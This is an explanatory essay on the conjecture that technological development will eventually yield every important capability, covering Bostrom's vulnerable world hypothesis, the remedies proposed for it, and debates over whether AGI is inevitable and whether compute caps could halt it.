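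Finally, slowing a technology in one place may only move the work. In 1996 Congress stopped federal funding for research that destroys human embryos, but private funders continued to pay for stem cell research, and several American states added money to stop researchers from moving abroad. Moving the work is a bigger problem if a rival can take the lead. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model two states that may use a risky technology before learning how to make it safe. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is not very capable, the trailing state holds back unless it catches up. A slowdown by the leader alone could therefore be dangerous if it let the other state catch up. This objection is much weaker against speeding up defences, because a vaccine developed abroad still protects people.

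### How much depends on the conjecture

If the conjecture is true and development continues, people can delay an important but dangerous capability for a long time but can't prevent it. Changing the order in which technologies arrive then looks like the natural policy, because it makes the delay useful. Bostrom relied on this assumption in 2002 when he recommended getting superintelligence early, writing that its dangers are ones "we will have to face at some point no matter what". If people could permanently do without both superintelligence and nanotechnology, a better order would not be enough to justify developing either.

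Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work, claims, however, that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies "in roughly the same order" whatever people choose, which would make reordering impossible. This is much stronger than the conjecture, which doesn't specify an order. Mechanize's evidence includes GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022, only about two years after enough computing power became available. That suggests that inventions follow quickly once the prerequisites exist and investors are eager. But some technologies don't depend on each other. As Drago writes, "You do not require bigger arrows to build bigger shields." The GPT-4 example doesn't show that the order is fixed in such cases, or when one of the technologies has few investors.

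The conjecture is also less reassuring than it may seem, because it covers only defences that are possible. If no defence against some weapon is physically possible, reordering research won't produce one. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis makes this a serious concern. It holds that continued development will reach capabilities likely to devastate any civilization governed as ours is.

If the conjecture is false, it may be possible to avoid a technology permanently, but that is not always the best option. In the earlier example, suppose a ban would either last forever or eventually fail and leave the same 30-year gap. A programme that shortened the gap to five years would give a 95% chance of survival. The ban would do better only if its chance of lasting forever were above about 81%. The ban might still be preferable if the defence were very uncertain, or if the technology offered few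 benefits, as with mirror life.

People can also try to stop a dangerous technology while they work on a defence against it. A 30-year ban would close the gap completely if work on the defence continued, even if the ban couldn't have lasted forever. The 2022 version of Sandbrink and colleagues' paper proposed delaying risky technologies, while their 2024 article, *Risk-sensitive innovation*, refers to delaying or halting them. Sandberg also thinks the danger of world-ending technologies is a good reason to try to prevent the conjecture from coming true. But he found no ban that was certain to hold, so he wants defences ready in case one fails.

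## Completion and the risk of a civilization-destroying invention

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from a giant urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are moderately harmful or mixed ones, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

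Bostrom's main example is nuclear weapons. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to make that only nine states have nuclear weapons. He imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had found that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Szilard could hardly have persuaded his colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why, and telling them would have spread the secret. If a government had closed the physics departments, the physicists it dismissed would have tried to guess the reason, and scientists abroad would have made the discovery anyway. Even if civilization had collapsed and forgotten the method, later physicists would have found it again.

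The vulnerable world hypothesis, which generalises from this story, is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization "extremely likely", unless the world has sufficiently left what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade.

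The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly how the world works now. States cannot reliably stop an individual or small group from doing something illegal, even when nearly everyone strongly opposes it. No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely. Most people want things like money, status and comfort, but a few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

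### Four types of vulnerability

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | Powerful actors have strong incentives to cause mass destruction | A nuclear first strike that the victim cannot answer |
| 2b | Very many people profit from small harms that add up | Global warming of 15–20°C instead of about 3°C |
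| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger, and people use it in good faith | A physics experiment that converts Earth into "strange matter" |

Physicists think the chance of a Type 0 disaster involving strange matter is negligible, but Bostrom worries that their calculations could contain a mistake. During the Second World War, American scientists correctly calculated that an atomic explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. In 1954 they calculated that a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo would yield between four and eight megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would not contribute.

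*Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) expects physicists' assurances about such experiments to meet more resistance today than they once did, but it warns against being paralysed by every new hypothesis. Anyone who multiplies the size of a disaster by its probability can let very unlikely but enormous dangers dictate every decision, a problem known as Pascal's mugging. This is a good reason not to reorganise the world because of strange matter, but it applies less to types 1 and 2, where the danger comes from ordinary motives and need not be very unlikely.

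Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

### Combining the two claims

The completion conjecture and the urn fit together as follows.

1. Scientific and technological development will not effectively cease.
2. If it does not, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide.
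3. Some of those capabilities would make devastation extremely likely in the semi-anarchic default condition.
4. So people will at some point obtain capabilities that make devastation extremely likely, unless they have left that condition by then.

Without the conjecture, people might be lucky and never draw the black ball. Suppose each new invention independently has a 0.1% chance of being one. The chance of drawing at least one black ball in *n* draws is

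*1 − 0.999ⁿ,*

which is about 63% after 1,000 draws and 99.3% after 5,000. After 1,000 draws, people would still have a 37% chance of having escaped.

Now suppose the urn holds 1,000 balls, one of them black, and people will eventually draw them all. The chance that they have drawn the black ball is 50% when the urn is half empty and 100% when it is empty. Luck can affect only when they draw the black ball, and only protection in place by then can help.

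The conjecture gives no reason to believe that the urn contains a black ball. If each of the 1,000 balls independently had a 0.1% chance of being black, there would be a 37% chance that none was, in which case people could safely empty the urn. Step 3 therefore needs separate support from physics, biology or the study of conflict.

The vulnerable world hypothesis assumes that technological development continues, but it does not require full completion. If people drew 950 of the 1,000 balls at random and only one ball were black, they would have a 95% chance of drawing it. If ten were black, they would almost certainly draw at least one. Bostrom's cautious version of the conjecture, which covers only "most" important capabilities, is therefore almost as worrying as the full version, unless people can choose which balls to leave.

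The argument also has a gap between steps 2 and 3, because the conjecture covers capabilities and not designs. People have been able to destroy a city with one bomb since 1945. In Szilard's imaginary discovery, the only new thing is a design so cheap that anyone can build it. To combine the two claims, one must therefore describe the capability as something like "one person can destroy a city" and show that it is physically possible. As far as anyone knows, it isn't possible with nuclear weapons. A biological weapon is a more plausible candidate, since a contagious agent could spread by itself after one release.

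### Restricting technology

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe: restricting technology, changing people's motives, preventive policing and global governance. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, famously advocated restriction. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species. Building a nuclear bomb takes rare materials and large facilities, but he feared that knowledge alone would be enough to misuse these newer technologies.

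Joy's remedy was relinquishment, which he called the "only realistic alternative" (quoted in Danaylov, 2010, *Bill Joy At TED*). He wanted people to stop developing technologies that are too dangerous and to limit their pursuit of some kinds of knowledge. The American decision in 1969 to give up biological weapons encouraged him, though the Soviet Union kept developing its own. Joy accepted that checking compliance would require inspections on an unprecedented scale and would intrude on privacy.

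*Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), an early reply to Joy, dismissed his ideas about relinquishment as unrealistic and accused him of ignoring earlier work on future technologies. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had alarmed Joy, accepted narrow limits, such as limits on machines that could replicate in the wild, but thought giving up whole fields would drive the work underground.

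Bostrom takes a similar position. Because he counts ideas and ways of organising people as technology, stopping all development would mean stopping nearly all inventive activity everywhere. He thinks this is hardly realistic and would do so much harm that it would itself be an existential catastrophe. But he supports giving up especially dangerous lines of work. His example is using lasers to enrich uranium, which could let states make bomb material in smaller plants that use less energy. Slightly cheaper nuclear power would hardly make up for that risk.

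Accepting the conjecture makes restriction look much weaker. The conjecture allows for a permanent end to all development, but not for a permanent ban on one important capability while other research continues. Hardly anybody wants to end all development, and the less drastic ban could only delay the capability.

The astronomer Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, thinks Bostrom gives up too soon on restricting technological development. He argues that each technology builds on others in ways experts can study, so inventors do not draw blindly from the urn. A mechanic knows which engine parts do what and which tend to fail, and so can approach a breakdown that may seem hopeless to a driver who knows nothing about engines. Ćirković wants researchers to map the space of possible technologies in the same way, find the black balls and leave them in the urn. He also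 finds it odd to let people invent freely and then watch everyone in case they misuse the results.

Bostrom partly anticipates this. He suggests imagining balls with textures that hint at their colours, and elastic bands that tie some balls together, so that pulling out one drags others along. The bands are a problem for Ćirković's plan, because a map may show that a dangerous technology lies next to several useful ones. A detailed map could also guide people who want the black balls. Even a perfect map would help people avoid black balls only for a while, unless the conjecture is false or the dangerous capabilities are not important enough for it to cover.

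### Changing people's motives

A type 1 technology would do much less harm if nobody wanted to cause mass destruction, but reducing the number of people who do, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", may help only a little. Suppose the number of attackers needed to devastate civilization could be anything from one to a million, with each of the six tenfold ranges equally likely. If 1,000 people are willing to attack, the chance that this is enough is three in six, or 50%. Halving their number to 500 reduces the chance only to about 45%. This is why Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut type 1 risk by just 5% or 10%.

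Changing motives enough to prevent disaster also seems hard in type 2b cases. Bostrom guesses that half the world's population would take a harmful action that saved each of them less than 1% of their income. If people became twice as altruistic, the saving needed to tempt them might rise to 2%, which would avert disaster only where the actual saving fell between the two figures. The prospects are better for type 2a, where only a few governments need to change. A technology that rewarded striking first would be much less frightening if the states that had it trusted each other as Finland and Sweden do.

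If the conjecture is true, changing people's motives becomes more valuable, because people can live with a dangerous capability if nobody wants to use it. The change would have to last as long as the capability, though, and for the most destructive type 1 technologies it would have to reach everyone.

### Policing and global governance

Bostrom therefore concentrates on the two weaknesses in how the world is governed. To show what extremely effective policing might involve, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones around the neck. He deliberately gives the device an Orwellian name, the "freedom tag". AI systems analyse the recordings and alert officers to suspicious activity. He calculates that if the system cost about $140 per person per year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1% of world GDP.

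Such policing could help with type 1, but it would not stop governments that have reasons to attack each other. For type 2a, Bostrom wants an institution that could order all states to dismantle a weapon and inspect them as closely as necessary. It could also make states share the cost of preventing a type 2b disaster. Neither policing nor such an institution would help much with type 0, because even people who cooperated perfectly would go ahead with a technology they mistakenly believed was safe.

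A worldwide surveillance system and international agreement would both have to be ready early. A laboratory might publish a result one week and a blogger might explain the next week how anyone could use it to kill millions, which would leave only days to respond. The surveillance system would take years to build, and international agreement can take decades. During the Cold War, both superpowers knew that nuclear war could destroy them, but they achieved only limited disarmament. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is a more encouraging precedent, though states sacrificed far less by giving up those chemicals than they would by giving up their main weapons.

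The conjecture strengthens the case for both remedies, because people will need a way to live with a dangerous capability if bans can only delay it. But anyone who assumes that bans must eventually fail cannot consistently assume that policing never will. If no defence is possible, the danger never ends, so even a small yearly risk accumulates. By the same arithmetic as the urn, a policing system with a 0.1% chance each year of missing a fatal attack would have a 63% chance of missing one within 1,000 years.

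A world with near-perfect policing and governance could also enforce a ban on dangerous research. Bans are fragile largely because many independent countries and laboratories could break them, which is a feature of the semi-anarchic condition. If people left that condition, they would have less reason to believe the conjecture, and restricting research might work.

### Defences and weapons that nobody uses

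An obvious objection is that people invent protective technologies as well as destructive ones. Bostrom allows for this by describing vulnerabilities that begin when a dangerous technology arrives and end when an affordable defence becomes available.

But a defence can come too late. If a danger and its defence arrive at random, independent dates within the same century, the danger comes first half the time, by 33 years on average. With ten such pairs, the chance that all ten defences come first is about 0.1%. Differential technological development can improve these odds, but Bostrom points out that it does not solve the problem if destruction still has the advantage at technological maturity. He thinks nuclear weapons may be such a case.

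His broad definition of technology allows another version of the objection. If the definition includes ways of designing institutions, the conjecture implies that people will eventually learn how to build a world government that works well, provided one is possible. But knowing how to build one would not make states join it.

Another objection is that people need not use a capability they have. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. This is good evidence about weapons that only a few governments can build, although historians dispute how much luck was involved. It is much weaker evidence about type 1, where almost anyone can use the technology, so non-use has to be almost universal to protect a civilization. If everyone could make a weapon that could destroy a city, and one person in a million would use it, there would be about 8,000 such people in the world.

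### When the remedy is the catastrophe

Surveillance and world government could themselves cause disasters. Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and that a world government would be a single point of failure. If a harmful ideology captured it, political progress might end for good. He also considers a future in which rulers with AI police and robot workers no longer need most of their subjects and have less to fear from killing them. He does not say whether the remedies would be worth these risks, and argues only that the possibility of a black ball is an additional reason in their favour.

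That reason can be outweighed. Suppose the remedies would reduce the chance of devastation from 20% to 2% but create a 10% chance of permanent tyranny. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the remedies are clearly worthwhile, since the total chance of disaster falls from 20% to about 12%. If the tyranny is twice as bad, they do slightly more harm than good. The tyranny might well be worse, because Bostrom's threshold for devastation is low enough that people could recover from it, whereas a regime supported by advanced technology might last indefinitely.

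Several critics think Bostrom's approach neglects this side of the comparison. *Democratising Risk* uses the term "response risk" for the danger that recommended responses to existential risk would do more harm than good, which it says has many historical precedents. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, describe the vulnerable world hypothesis as the most dramatic sign yet of where an uncritical attitude to security may lead. They also worry about who would decide what "humanity" needs, since a powerful state could present its own interests as everyone's. This is a serious objection to any actual proposal for global policing, but it does not show that there is no black ball. If there is one, critics who reject the remedies still need an answer to it.

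*Existential security* (Sears 2020), to which Hobson and Corry were responding, offers a less centralised answer based on mutual restraint and resilience, involving both nation states and global institutions. That may suit type 2 dangers, but it is harder to see how restraint among states would stop a lone attacker.

Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of the apocalyptic residual, so creeping surveillance might also enlarge the group it is meant to control. His example comes from Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, in which a young scientist, Ye Wenjie, watches Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to conquer Earth. The novel illustrates the idea but is not evidence for it. In the earlier calculation, doubling the number of willing attackers from 1,000 to 2,000 would raise the chance of devastation only from 50% to 55%,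 an increase that might be worth accepting for policing that stopped most of them.

One compromise is to build a surveillance system but leave most of it switched off until an emergency. Bostrom concedes that this would still make oppression easier, because whoever controlled the system could switch it on. He suggests designs in which several independent bodies must give permission and officials see only the information they need, but leaves open how well these would work.

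### Collapse without a black ball

Civilization might also collapse even if every invention were harmless on its own. Manheim argues in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020) that technologies increasingly depend on one another, and that companies build them for efficiency rather than resilience. A farm once needed a family, a blacksmith and some draught animals, and could borrow from its neighbours when something went wrong. A modern farm may depend on satellites, computer chips and distant servers, which can fail for thousands of farms at once.

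Suppose a civilization needs 1,000 systems, each with an independent 0.1% chance of failing in a given year. As with the urn, the chance that at least one fails is 63%. If each system had an equally reliable, independent backup, the chance that at least one system and its backup both fail that year would be about 0.1%. But backups are often less independent than they seem. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, carmakers discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from the same factory, which the disaster had shut down.

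Manheim hypothesizes that if development continues indefinitely, fragility will grow until a shock big enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain. He acknowledges that this rests on several assumptions. At least one critical system, such as farming or transport, must keep becoming more efficient and less resilient. Resources must not become so abundant that people can easily maintain backups, and some weaknesses must remain hard to spot. He also grants that growing complexity does not always bring fragility, since engineers have designed computer networks to be resilient.

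Fragility requires different remedies than single inventions do, though Manheim does not say which is the greater danger. Policing and changing people's motives would not help, because nobody intends the collapse. Restricting technology and strengthening global governance might help. Investing in resilience would also help, but companies tend to neglect it because they bear only part of the losses from a wider failure.

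The conjecture is also less of an obstacle here, because it implies that people will obtain important capabilities but not that they will come to depend on them. A farmer, for example, can let a distant server control the irrigation and still keep a hand pump.

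## Whether artificial general intelligence is bound to be built

Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) vary, but the term usually means an AI system that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive work. People who call AGI inevitable may mean that it is possible, that somebody will build it eventually, that somebody will build it soon, or that it will come from improving today's language models. These are separate claims, since AGI could be possible but never built, or it could be built next decade through a method nobody has tried yet.

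The completion conjecture is only about whether AGI will eventually be built, not when or with what design. It assumes that AGI is possible.

Whether the conjecture covers AGI depends on how one describes the capability. Much of what people want from AGI, such as new medicines, might come from narrower systems. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is extremely useful to biologists even though it can't do unrelated tasks such as writing a letter. If the capability is "developing medicines quickly", AGI is only one of several ways to obtain it. The conjecture implies AGI only if the important basic capability is having machines do whatever cognitive work people can do. That description is reasonable, since such machines could also do jobs that nobody has thought of yet, but it is an extra assumption.

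### Why many people expect it

The best evidence that AGI is possible is the human brain, a working example of general intelligence that weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on roughly 20 watts. Most imagined technologies have no working example, so engineers have to calculate whether they would work. The physicist Roger Penrose has argued that human understanding involves something no computation can reproduce, though few computer scientists agree. Even if he were right, engineers might still build a machine that used the same physics as the brain.

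A working example does not show that engineers can build one from where they are. AI has an advantage here because partial success is easy to recognise and often profitable. A system that can do a tenth of a programmer's job already has customers, and its developers can see which changes make it better. Someone trying to open a safe whose dials give no click until all ten are right has no such feedback. AI also lacks one of the conditions that Maas found in cases of successful restraint, that the technology yielded nothing profitable along the way.

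Developers also have several possible routes to artificial general intelligence. They can make language models larger, train them by trial and error, build systems that learn from video or robots, or try to copy the brain. Only one route has to work, so a permanent ban would have to block them all. The rewards for success are large enough that Meta offered one researcher a billion dollars, Drago reports, and had to add a reported $500 million after he refused.

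Most experts who make forecasts think AGI is likely but not certain this century. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey of an expert panel that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2026. The median answer was an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panellists will agree that AGI exists. The institute defines AGI as a system that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. If AGI does arrive this century, the experts' median date is 2050. Together, these answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, although medians from separate questions don't combine exactly. The 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive before 2100 covers both "after 2100" and "never", so the survey is compatible with the conjecture being certainly true.

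### Mechanize's argument

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) go much further and claim that physical constraints and economic incentives have already fixed the future course of civilization "to a first approximation". They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, which reaches the valley floor despite any barriers people put in its way. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work.

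One argument that artificial general intelligence is bound to be built is that "the tech tree is discovered, not forged." The evidence offered is that separate people often make the same invention. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones. Civilizations also converge. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he found irrigated fields, street grids, taxes and a hereditary nobility, much as in Spain.

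Simultaneous invention is good evidence that individual inventors are replaceable. It is weaker evidence about societies, because Hall and Héroult had both learned the same chemistry and could both use the newly improved electric generators. Kelly (2010) quotes a question from an older discussion of six men who each claimed to have applied electricity to railways: "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?" Any such inevitability depends on the railroad and electric motors already existing. AGI may likewise be close to inevitable given abundant chips and thousands of well-funded researchers, but governments can influence the supply of both.

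Drago disputes the comparison between civilizations. He doesn't accept that the Aztecs lacked carts because they had no suitable animals, since people can push carts and llamas can pull them. The Romans' durable concrete went out of use for well over a thousand years. Large parts of Africa, Asia and the Americas never invented the state, which Barnett and colleagues list among the things civilizations converge on. One could reply that wheels, concrete and states eventually reached all these places, but Drago considers this unfalsifiable and adds that spreading an invention is different from making it.

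His examples refute the claim that every society develops the same things in the same order. They are weaker evidence against the idea that humanity will reach AGI, because only one society needs to build it. *No True Scotland*, which defends the relevance of premodern cases, also grants that people can learn more from societies closer to their own. AI researchers around the world read the same papers and use similar chips, so if one group overlooks a promising method, another will probably try it.

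**"We do not control our technological trajectory."** Barnett and colleagues accept that regulation nearly ended the growth of nuclear power in the United States, but they think this was easy because coal, oil and gas could replace it. They argue that the real test is a technology with no substitute, such as nuclear weapons, which many countries built despite efforts to stop them. They add that Catholic monarchies failed to control printing, Britain failed to keep its industrial machinery from leaving the country in the early nineteenth century, and the United States failed to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s. They concede that human cloning looks like a counterexample, but they respond that it became feasible only about a generation ago and would take decades to give anyone an advantage.

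Printing, industrial machinery and encryption all existed before governments tried to restrict them. These cases show how hard it is to stop an invention from spreading, which is different from preventing its invention. Even the spread can be slow, as when China kept silk production secret from the West for centuries, although foreign merchants would have made fortunes from it.

Nuclear weapons are the best of the examples given. No treaty stopped people from developing them, but governments did limit how many states had them and how many they kept. Most states that considered a bomb never acquired a lasting arsenal, and the world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. Whether that sort of control would be enough for AGI depends on how much damage the first few systems could do.

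Drago objects that Barnett and colleagues narrow their claim. They first say that technologies emerge almost spontaneously once the conditions are right, but later say that only those with a decisive advantage are unstoppable. He suspects that they judge whether a technology had such an advantage by whether people developed it, which would make the claim impossible to test. This is a fair warning about past cases, but one can often estimate an advantage beforehand. A machine that could do any office job for less than a worker's wage would clearly be worth a great deal, so AGI meets the narrower condition. However, few technologies have offered a comparable advantage, so the evidence that such an advantage makes a technology unstoppable is weak.

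Drago also points out that the AI industry depended on choices that incentives did not require. Google published its 2017 paper on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, instead of keeping it secret. Donors who expected no return helped start OpenAI, and most people at OpenAI did not expect ChatGPT to succeed. He thinks such choices brought AGI decades closer. If he is right, that is an important effect, but it leaves open whether people can prevent AGI.

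Barnett and colleagues argue that "full automation is inevitable" and that AI will replace workers, not just assist them. They give the example of cleaning a room. A person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be there, but a company can send a thousand robots to a thousand rooms. They expect the same reasoning to apply to nearly every job and think any country that refuses to automate will fall far behind.

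This is a claim about how machines will be used as well as what they can do. Even if engineers can build a machine for every job, voters may keep human judges and parents may prefer human nannies. Drago also thinks Mechanize underestimates how well tools that assist people will compete. There are more individual workers than large employers, so the makers of such tools would have more customers and faster feedback, and their products might improve the way solar panels did. He worries that this market could disappear if too many people lose their jobs first, so he wants investment in it now.

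His argument gives better reason to think that replacement isn't inevitable than to think that AGI isn't. Companies usually build assistants and autonomous agents on the same underlying models. An assistant that could help with every step of every job would already be close to AGI, whether or not anyone let it work alone. Some of the alternatives he proposes would not be close to AGI, especially narrow systems that are each superhuman in one field. But these would permanently keep people from building AGI only if they satisfied nearly everyone who might otherwise want it.

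The claim that no country can safely refuse to build AGI also depends on countries remaining as bad at cooperating as they are now. Better forecasting and better ways to check compliance could make cooperation easier, and AI might help with both. Nobody knows whether such tools will be developed before AGI.

**"Full automation is desirable."** Barnett and colleagues end by predicting that full automation will bring enormous wealth and cures that greatly extend life. This matters for whether anyone should speed automation up, but not for whether it is inevitable. Drago quotes an article from earlier in 2025 in which Barnett guessed that wages had about a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and two in three within a century. Barnett thinks people could still live well on investments, welfare and charity. Drago replies that this would leave everyone dependent on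 the generosity of whoever owns the machines.

*Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to Mechanize by a writer who largely accepts that technology shapes society, focuses on how a society reaches an outcome. Britain was probably bound to lose its empire, but while Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, the partition of India displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. The essay also objects to the stream metaphor, because plenty of the world's water is in lakes and glaciers, and some ice has stayed frozen for over a million years.

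Critics have noted that the Mechanize essay closes with a recruitment notice for software engineers. *Automation Is a Myth*, a book on the rhetoric of automation, argues that this rhetoric is a myth because it hides the people who make the decisions and what they stand to gain. Drago compares Mechanize to Marx, who regarded revolution as a law of history but still wrote a pamphlet calling for one. The comparison is less damaging than it sounds, because someone can consistently believe that a thing will happen anyway and want it sooner. But if it is worth working to bring AGI forward by ten years, then people who fear it have just as much reason to work to delay it.

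### A proof that machines cannot learn to think like people

The most ambitious argument against inevitability is mathematical. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), the cognitive scientists van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim to prove that no practical method can create human-like intelligence by learning from data.

They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can collect as many examples as she likes of situations and what people do in them. She must find a program *A*, below a certain length, that responds in a human-like way somewhat more often than random guessing would. In symbols, for a situation *s* drawn at random,

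*Pr[A(s) is in B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).*

Here *B* is the set of all possible responses, *B_s* is the set of human-like responses to the situation *s*, and *n* is the size of the situation's description. The margin ε(*n*) may shrink as *n* grows, but not too quickly. If there are ten possible responses and only one is human-like, guessing succeeds 10% of the time, so a program that succeeded 11% of the time might qualify. This is a very low standard for intelligence, so if even this is out of reach, AGI surely is too.

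The proof shows that a fast method for Ingenia's task would also solve a problem that other researchers had already shown to be NP-hard. In that problem, someone receives pairs of data, each consisting of a string of bits *x* and a single bit *y*. Either a short program can predict *y* from *x* perfectly, or no short program can do noticeably better than a coin flip, and the task is to tell which. If Ingenia had a fast method, one could run it on these pairs and see whether it found a program that predicts *y* better than a coin flip. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would give fast methods for a huge family of problems that computer scientists have tried and failed to solve quickly.

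Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in this argument. To solve the hard problem, Ingenia's method would have to work on any data that a computer can efficiently generate, including data scrambled by a cipher. But her task is to learn from human behaviour, which is highly structured. Chess players, for example, make legal moves. A method could work well on human behaviour and fail completely on scrambled data.

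Guerzhoy shows how much this matters by replacing human behaviour in the proof with photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection for testing image recognition. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would show that computers can't learn to classify these photographs, which they have done well since 2012, or even to tell bright pictures from dark ones. The same mistake would rule out school timetabling, because the general problem is NP-hard. Schools still produce timetables every year because their own cases are not the worst possible ones.

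One summary of the theorem, by the Dutch-language site Neerlandistiek (2024), describes the task as NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". This condition is important because every successful learning system makes such assumptions. Image-recognition networks, for instance, are built to detect the same small patterns anywhere in a picture. Nobody knows whether a suitable set of assumptions exists for human thought in general, but the proof does not rule one out.

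Guerzhoy considers the gap hard to repair. A valid proof would need a precise mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, which nobody has. One could instead look for a part of human behaviour that no machine can learn. For example, people can encrypt a message with pencil and paper, and no program could learn to predict the result without the secret key. But to act like a person, an AI system would only need to encrypt messages itself, which computers already do.

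The public version of the claim was stronger than the paper's. According to the Belgian magazine Computable, there will never be enough computing power to create human-level AGI through machine learning. As quoted by Thaller (2024) in *AI and ML*, the paper describes the task as NP-hard and therefore "possible in principle". If the proof worked and learning from human behaviour were the only route to AGI, the conjecture would fail because the task is too hard, as with the lost encryption key. Guerzhoy has not shown that AGI is achievable, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved it inevitable.

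In a September 2026 article in the French magazine Alliancy, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He thinks machines need to learn how the physical world behaves, largely from video and other sensory data, so that they can predict the effects of their actions and plan. He left Meta to start a company that is trying to build highly capable AI this way. If he is right, AGI may take longer than many people expect, but his view gives little reason to think it will never be built.

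### Could governments enforce a halt?

Even if AGI is feasible and profitable, governments might be able to prevent it from being built by controlling the chips needed to train it. Training the most capable models takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which need large buildings and a lot of electricity. Very few companies can make such chips. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced ones, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. If the governments concerned agreed, they could track new chips much as inspectors track enriched uranium.

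In November 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superintelligent AI likely to cause human extinction, drafted a treaty on these lines. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. A thousand H100s running at 40% of their top speed could reach the training limit in about a month. The limit is about a twentieth of the roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations that the research group Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-4 in 2022.

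This proposal seriously challenges the idea that nobody could stop AGI, but it has two weak points. First, the chip supply may not stay concentrated. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype of the kind of lithography machine that only ASML sells, although it had not yet made working chips. Second, inspectors would have to find the millions of AI chips that companies already own.

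The other weak point is that researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing. If the amount needed falls threefold every year, then after five years a run just within the limit would match one that once took 243 times as much computing. If the amount needed has fallen at that rate since 2022, a model as good as the original GPT-4 can already be trained with about 2.5 × 10²³ operations, which the treaty would allow.

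How long a cap lasts therefore depends on how far AGI is above it. If AGI would take *R* operations with today's methods, the cap is *C*, and the requirement falls by a factor of *f* each year, the cap stops working after

*t = ln(R/C) / ln f*

years. Nobody knows *R*. The table assumes 10²⁸ operations, which is 10,000 times the proposed cap, and compares several estimates of *f*.

| Estimate | Yearly reduction in computing needed | Reduction after five years | Years until a 10,000-fold gap closes |
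|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | Under 1.5-fold | Under 8-fold | Over 22 |
| Hernandez and Brown, image recognition | 1.7-fold | 13-fold | 18 |
| Ho and colleagues, lowest | 1.8-fold | 20-fold | 16 |
| Ho and colleagues, central | 2.8-fold | 180-fold | 9 |
| Amodei | 4-fold | 1,024-fold | 7 |
| Ho and colleagues, highest | 5.3-fold | 4,096-fold | 6 |
| Scher | 60-fold | 780 million-fold | 2 |

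Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, then at OpenAI, found in 2020 that the computing needed to reach a fixed score in image recognition had halved every 16 months since 2012. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and elsewhere estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the halving time for language models was eight months, with a range of five to 14. Anthropic's Dario Amodei guessed in January 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. Scher argued for a much higher figure in a December 2025 post, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

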